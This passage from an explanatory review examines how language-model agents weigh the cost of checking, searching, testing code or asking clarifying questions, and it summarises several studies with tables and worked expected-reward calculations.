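The paper's main text gives a rule for the boxes. The agent should commit to the most likely box if its probability is above the discount factor, and otherwise check that box. This rule is right for two boxes, because one check is enough to identify the right box, but it can be wrong for three.

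Suppose the three boxes are equally likely and the discount factor is 0.4. Guessing at once earns 1/3, or 0.333. If the agent checks a box first, it finds the prize a third of the time. Otherwise two boxes remain, and the agent does better to guess between them (a one-in-two chance) than to shrink its reward again. Checking first therefore earns

0.4 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 0.267

The simple rule would have the agent check, because 0.333 is below 0.4, but guessing is better. The algorithm in the paper's appendix gets this case right. It commits to the likeliest box when

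q ≥ γ × (q + (1 − q) × V)

Here q is the probability of that box, γ is the discount factor, and V is the agent's expected payoff from the remaining boxes if the check finds nothing. With two boxes, V is 1 and the condition reduces to the simple rule. With three equally likely boxes, the two rules disagree when γ is between 1/3 and 1/2.

Ding and colleagues used the algorithm in the appendix to score the agents on 100 games with varying probabilities and discount factors. "Reasoning" in the table means the model wrote out its working before acting.

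| What the model had | Games that matched the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Price, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| Price, reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Price and probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Price and probabilities, reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Best policy | 100% | 0.649 |

Most of the rise from 23% to 94% comes from having more information rather than from better judgement. The best policy uses the probabilities, which the model that scored 23% didn't have. An agent that reasoned perfectly but had to treat the boxes as equally likely would average about 0.50 over these discount factors, so the model's 0.476 was already close to the most it could get without them.

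In one of the paper's examples, the boxes had chances of 4%, 68% and 28%, and the discount factor was 0.2. Without those percentages, the reasoning model correctly worked out that it should guess at once, but it had no basis for choosing a box.

The model also needed to write out its reasoning. In the same example, a model that had the percentages but didn't do this checked the 4% box, then the 68% box, and then guessed the last one. That plan earns about 0.05 on average, while guessing the 68% box immediately earns 0.68.

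### Searching or answering from memory

Ding and colleagues tested question answering on 1,000 questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. Each question had its own discount factor, drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.65, so a search always reduced the reward by at least 35%.

| Agent | Questions it searched on | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
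| Always searches | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
| Prompted, no reasoning | 97.7% | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| Prompted, reasoning | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| Prompted, reasoning, with its chance of being right | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

Never searching earns about the same as always searching, because recklessly skipping low-priced searches that would have helped loses about as much as making searches that aren't worth their price. The agent that didn't reason searched on nearly every question, whatever the price. It was also the most accurate in the table, so a test that scored only accuracy would have ranked it first.

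Whether an agent should search depends on the discount factor and the question. Searching is worthwhile when the discount factor times the chance of being right after a search is at least the chance of being right without one. If searching leads to a correct answer 57.8% of the time, the agent should answer from memory when its chance of being right without searching is above about 12% at a discount factor of 0.2, or above about 35% at a factor of 0.6.

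An agent could do fairly well by looking only at the price. If it searched exactly when the factor was above 0.39, it would earn about 0.26. The prompted model earned 0.283 while responding only weakly to the price, so it must have had some ability to tell which questions it could answer. Ding and colleagues describe it as answering when it could produce a plausible candidate and searching otherwise.

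They then supplied the missing probability by asking the model how confident it was and correcting its stated confidence against its past record. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.618 to 0.029. If the original gap was nearly all overconfidence, the model's stated confidence was about 84% on questions that it got right 23% of the time. An agent that acted on that figure wouldn't search even if searching were free, because it was right only 58% of the time after a search.

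With the corrected figure, the model searched much more when the search cost was low and less when it was high, and its choices matched the best rule more often than the other agents' choices did. But its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. On 1,000 questions, chance could move each average by roughly that much, and the paper reports no significance test, so the change in behaviour is better evidence than the change in reward.

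### A habit of testing first

The file-reading task has three hidden features: the character that separates the columns, the type of quotation mark, and whether to skip the first row. The file's name gives hints. For instance, "_tsv" in the name makes tabs more likely. Each test reveals one feature, and each run of the code shrinks the reward as much as ρ tests would, where ρ is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4.

A good agent should change whether it tests or runs its code first as ρ changes. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.8, and the agent's best guess about each of three features is right 67% of the time, so all three guesses are right about 30% of the time. The agent can test all three features and then run its code, or run its code on a guess and test them all only if that fails.

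| Price of running code | Test everything first | Run the code first |
|---|---|---|
| half a test (ρ = 0.5) | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| four tests (ρ = 4) | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Running the code first is better when a run is cheap, and testing first is better when a run is expensive.

The prompted model always tested before first running its code, whatever the price. Ding and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned more reward than usual. The reward included the prices, and the training tasks covered all four values of ρ. Training reduced the average number of tests per task from 2.67 to 2.13 and raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the model still tested before its first run on every task, at every price.

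The training method may explain this. The model made eight attempts at each task, and training favoured the better ones. If the model almost never ran its code first, almost no group of eight included an attempt that did, so training could rarely reinforce the habit, however well it would have worked. A designer can therefore set exactly the right penalty for checking in the reward and still not change a habit, because the agent never tries the alternative.

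Giving the agent the probabilities changed this. A much smaller model that had learned to predict the file's format from its name was right 67% of the time, about as often as the randomness in the task allowed. With these predictions in its prompt, the agent sometimes ran its code first even before training. After training, its average reward was 0.268. The next table shows how much the trained agent with predictions gained over three alternatives, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences.

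| ρ | Over the agent trained without predictions | Over always testing everything first | Over always running the code first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.022* | +0.085* | +0.015 |
| 1 | +0.012* | +0.051* | +0.006 |
| 2 | +0.003 | +0.017* | +0.015 |
| 4 | −0.001 | −0.002 | +0.029* |

The agent with predictions did better than the agent without them only where the penalty for running code was low, which is where a test-first habit does harm. At the highest penalty, the habit happened to be right. A simple fixed rule was also hard to beat where it suited the penalties. The adaptive agent's advantage was that it did reasonably well in all four conditions.

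Telling an agent how sure to be is useful only if the figure is fairly accurate. When Ding and colleagues corrupted the predictions until they were right only 52% of the time, the average reward fell to 0.251, slightly below the 0.259 that the agent earned when it trained without predictions. When they made the predictions wrong and 95% confident, the reward fell to 0.203, below the untrained model's 0.229.

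### Small models and short tasks

No agent could check endlessly in these tasks. Two checks remove all uncertainty in the box task, the question-answering agent can search only once, and the file has three features to test. Giving an answer also ends the run, whereas Bostrom's agent can keep recounting its paperclips after making them. Over-verification here means two or three wasted checks, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that could gather resources to check more.

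The agents also lost no reward for thinking. The reasoning model wrote several paragraphs of arithmetic to decide on a single guess in the box task. If each paragraph had reduced its reward, the agent without reasoning might have scored higher on some games. An experiment that deducted reward for every word would be closer to a real service, where the provider pays to generate each one.

The file-reading task was also simplified in that it offered only priced tests and priced runs, so the agents couldn't get around the price. In ordinary programming, an agent unsure of a file's format could print the first few lines, which the designer might not have priced.

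The results also may not apply to larger models, which may know more about which formats go with which file names or may respond to the price without help. Size alone wasn't enough in tests by Mohamadi and colleagues, where frontier models barely responded to a stated penalty for mistakes. But newer models have since replaced those, and the tests were about whether to abstain, not whether to check. Ding and colleagues say that longer tasks may need stronger reasoning, because the agent has to revise its beliefs as it goes and consider checks that are useful only together.

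### Training with a price on every search

Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, found that penalising searches during training can help a model abstain as well as search less. They rewarded a model for accurate answers and penalised it for searching, so it should search only when it can't answer accurately on its own. A designer can then treat a request to search as a sign that the model should abstain, and have it say "I don't know" instead.

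They tested the method on three sets of factual questions. On questions that require combining several facts, it was 7.6% more accurate than earlier methods for reducing searches. It also abstained about as well as methods designed for abstaining, which, unlike this one, need someone to establish in advance which questions the model can answer.

The price then determines how cautious the model is. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a search has a price of 0.2, and the model is right 80% of the time after searching. It should search when its chance of being right without searching is below 60%, so it will also abstain below 60%. To make it abstain below 75%, a designer would need to set the price at 0.05.

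If the model would be right only 30% of the time after a search, the same 0.2 penalty makes searching worthwhile only when its chance of being right from memory is below 10%. A model with a 15% chance would answer from memory, although a person would surely prefer it to abstain. A request to search shows that the model expects the search to be worth the penalty, which amounts to admitting ignorance only on topics where searching usually works.

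A penalty on searching during training can also make an agent search too little. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), a paper on an agent that answers questions about images, compares several rewards for the same small model. One version multiplied the reward by 0.9 if the agent used a search tool at all. The agent trained this way was "tool-shy" and searched too little on questions that needed outside knowledge.

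A factor of 0.9 is a mild penalty for an agent that searches well. If searching raises its chance of being right from 10% to 60%, its expected reward rises from 0.10 to 0.54. But a model that hasn't yet learned to search well might raise its chance only from 10% to 11%. Its expected reward would then be 0.099, slightly less than for answering at once, and training would push it away from searching before it had learned how. This may be what happened, though the comparison doesn't establish the cause. A designer could test the explanation by adding the penalty only after the agent had learned to search well.

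Another version made the reverse mistake, giving the agent a bonus for any tool call, useful or not. More predictably, this agent searched on almost every question. The paper's weights imply that a correct answer adds 0.7 to the reward and searching adds 0.2, so searching raises the expected reward even if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by as much as 28 percentage points.

Both of these rewards treated every search alike. The paper's preferred reward also encouraged particular searches, but only when the question required them. This guides the agent better than a uniform search penalty can, as long as someone can label which searches were necessary.

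### Training with many prices

A designer who expects the price to change could train a model on many prices and state the current one in the prompt. This doesn't always work, as the file-reading agent shows, but it has worked for questions to the user. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes an assistant that receives the prices as part of its input.

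For each question and each set of prices, the researchers sampled several conversations and scored each by its accuracy minus the prices charged. They then trained the assistant to imitate the highest-scoring conversation, and repeated the process. The best conversation may include a clarifying question when the price of asking is low and none when it is high, so the assistant trains on examples in which only the price differs.

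They tested it on AmbigQA, where the assistant answers ambiguous questions from memory, and on Pacific, where it also has a document and a table. The trained models adjusted properly to the prices, but models that only saw the prices in their prompts didn't, even when they reasoned step by step first. This fits the results for the prompted Qwen model, which mentioned the price of a search in some of its reasoning but often didn't base its decision on it.

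The trained assistant and the file-reading agent both saw varied prices, so variety alone can't explain why one adapted and the other didn't. Their tasks and training methods also differed in several ways. One plausible explanation is that an assistant's ordinary samples already include some conversations with a clarifying question and some without, so training can favor one kind over the other.

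### Asking the user at five different prices

Dong and colleagues also compared their value-of-information agent, at five prices, with simpler agents that either asked a fixed number of questions or stopped at a fixed level of confidence. The researchers tuned the simpler agents separately for each price. The scores below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and combine an animal-guessing game with a medical task.

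| Price of a question | Best tuned alternative | Its score | Score of the value-of-information agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | stop at 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | stop at 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | stop at 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The best fixed stopping rule changes a great deal as the price per question rises. Stopping at 90% confidence is best when the price is low, but stopping at 50% is better at a price of 0.10, and asking nothing is better at 0.20. An agent that kept a threshold tuned at a low price would therefore ask far too many questions at a higher one.

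The value-of-information agent did best at the three lowest prices but not at the two highest. It looks only one question ahead, but that would make it stop too soon. It more likely asked too many questions because it overestimated their value.

The cause may be the way the method revises its beliefs. To value a question, it adds an imagined answer to the conversation and asks the model for new probabilities, which need not obey Bayes' rule. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely, a correct one is worth 10, and the question has nothing to do with either. A Bayesian agent would stay at 50% whatever the answer, so the question would be worth nothing. But if the model moves to 70% for one diagnosis after a "yes" and 70% for the other after a "no", its expected utility seems to rise from 5 to 7. The method would then value the question at 2, ten times the highest price in the table. The paper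 doesn't report whether this happened, but it did find the model's probabilities less accurate on medical diagnosis than on animals.

At low prices, an inflated estimate does little harm, because many questions are worth asking anyway. At high prices, it leads the agent to keep asking questions it should skip. A designer could reduce the problem by checking, for a sample of questions, whether the model's updated probabilities, averaged over the possible answers, match its initial ones.

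Agents that ask better questions can also need fewer of them, even when the penalty for asking stays the same. *Asking What Matters* describes a small model that asks for missing details in software tasks. Its training rewarded questions about information that affects whether the task succeeds and that users could realistically supply. The model helped solve as many underspecified problems as GPT-5 did, with 41% fewer questions.

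### Learning when to stop

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise when they had enough information. They point out that a model trained only on successful conversations may learn to stop because the conversation is long or the last reply sounded confident, when the real reason to stop was a particular answer from the patient.

The researchers' solution was to train a smaller model on pairs of nearly identical conversations. In the medical version, one model questions a simulated patient and another gives the diagnosis when the questions end. The researchers looked for a single question and answer that raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50%, and labelled the conversation that ended there "terminate". They then replaced the last question with one that left the chance below 30%, and labelled that conversation "continue". The large model GPT-4o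 wrote an explanation for each label, and the smaller model learned from the labels and explanations.

For mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues removed longer stretches of reasoning, because deleting one step often changed too little. They report that models trained with their method gathered information more efficiently and solved more tasks than models fine-tuned in other ways, in both medicine and mathematics. One of their measures compares the trained model with a rule that stops after the same average number of steps, so a model can't do well on it merely by checking more.

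The stated objective discounts the reward for every step, but much of the training leaves out this discount. One medical variant also used reinforcement learning, which gave the model +1 for stopping once its chance of success was at least 50%, or for continuing while it was lower. This threshold stays fixed however steep the discount is. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success, and one more question would raise that to 90% while multiplying the reward by 0.99. Asking would raise its expected reward from 0.50 to 0.89, but the training would reward it for stopping.

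Liu and colleagues also mention that extra text in a language model's input can lead it to focus on something irrelevant, a problem that the standard theory of information leaves out. Good's theorem doesn't apply to such a model, because a misleading document may keep it from revising its beliefs by Bayes' rule or returning to its original choice. Another search can therefore do harm even when it uses almost no resources, so the chance of a worse decision should count against searching.

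Search seems to make models worse at deciding when not to answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with and without search on answerable and unanswerable questions. With search, the models answered more of the answerable questions correctly but were worse at declining to answer the unanswerable ones. Their ability to decline fell most on questions that left out necessary context. Many models searched repeatedly on questions that no document could answer, then answered anyway.

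An agent that valued its searches correctly would stop early on such a question, because each search would be worth almost nothing. These models behaved more like the paperclip agent with a confidence threshold it can never reach.

More reasoning made this worse. As reasoning effort increased, the models got more of the answerable questions right but abstained less often on the unanswerable ones. The extra effort therefore made the models think more about both kinds of question without making them better at telling the two apart.
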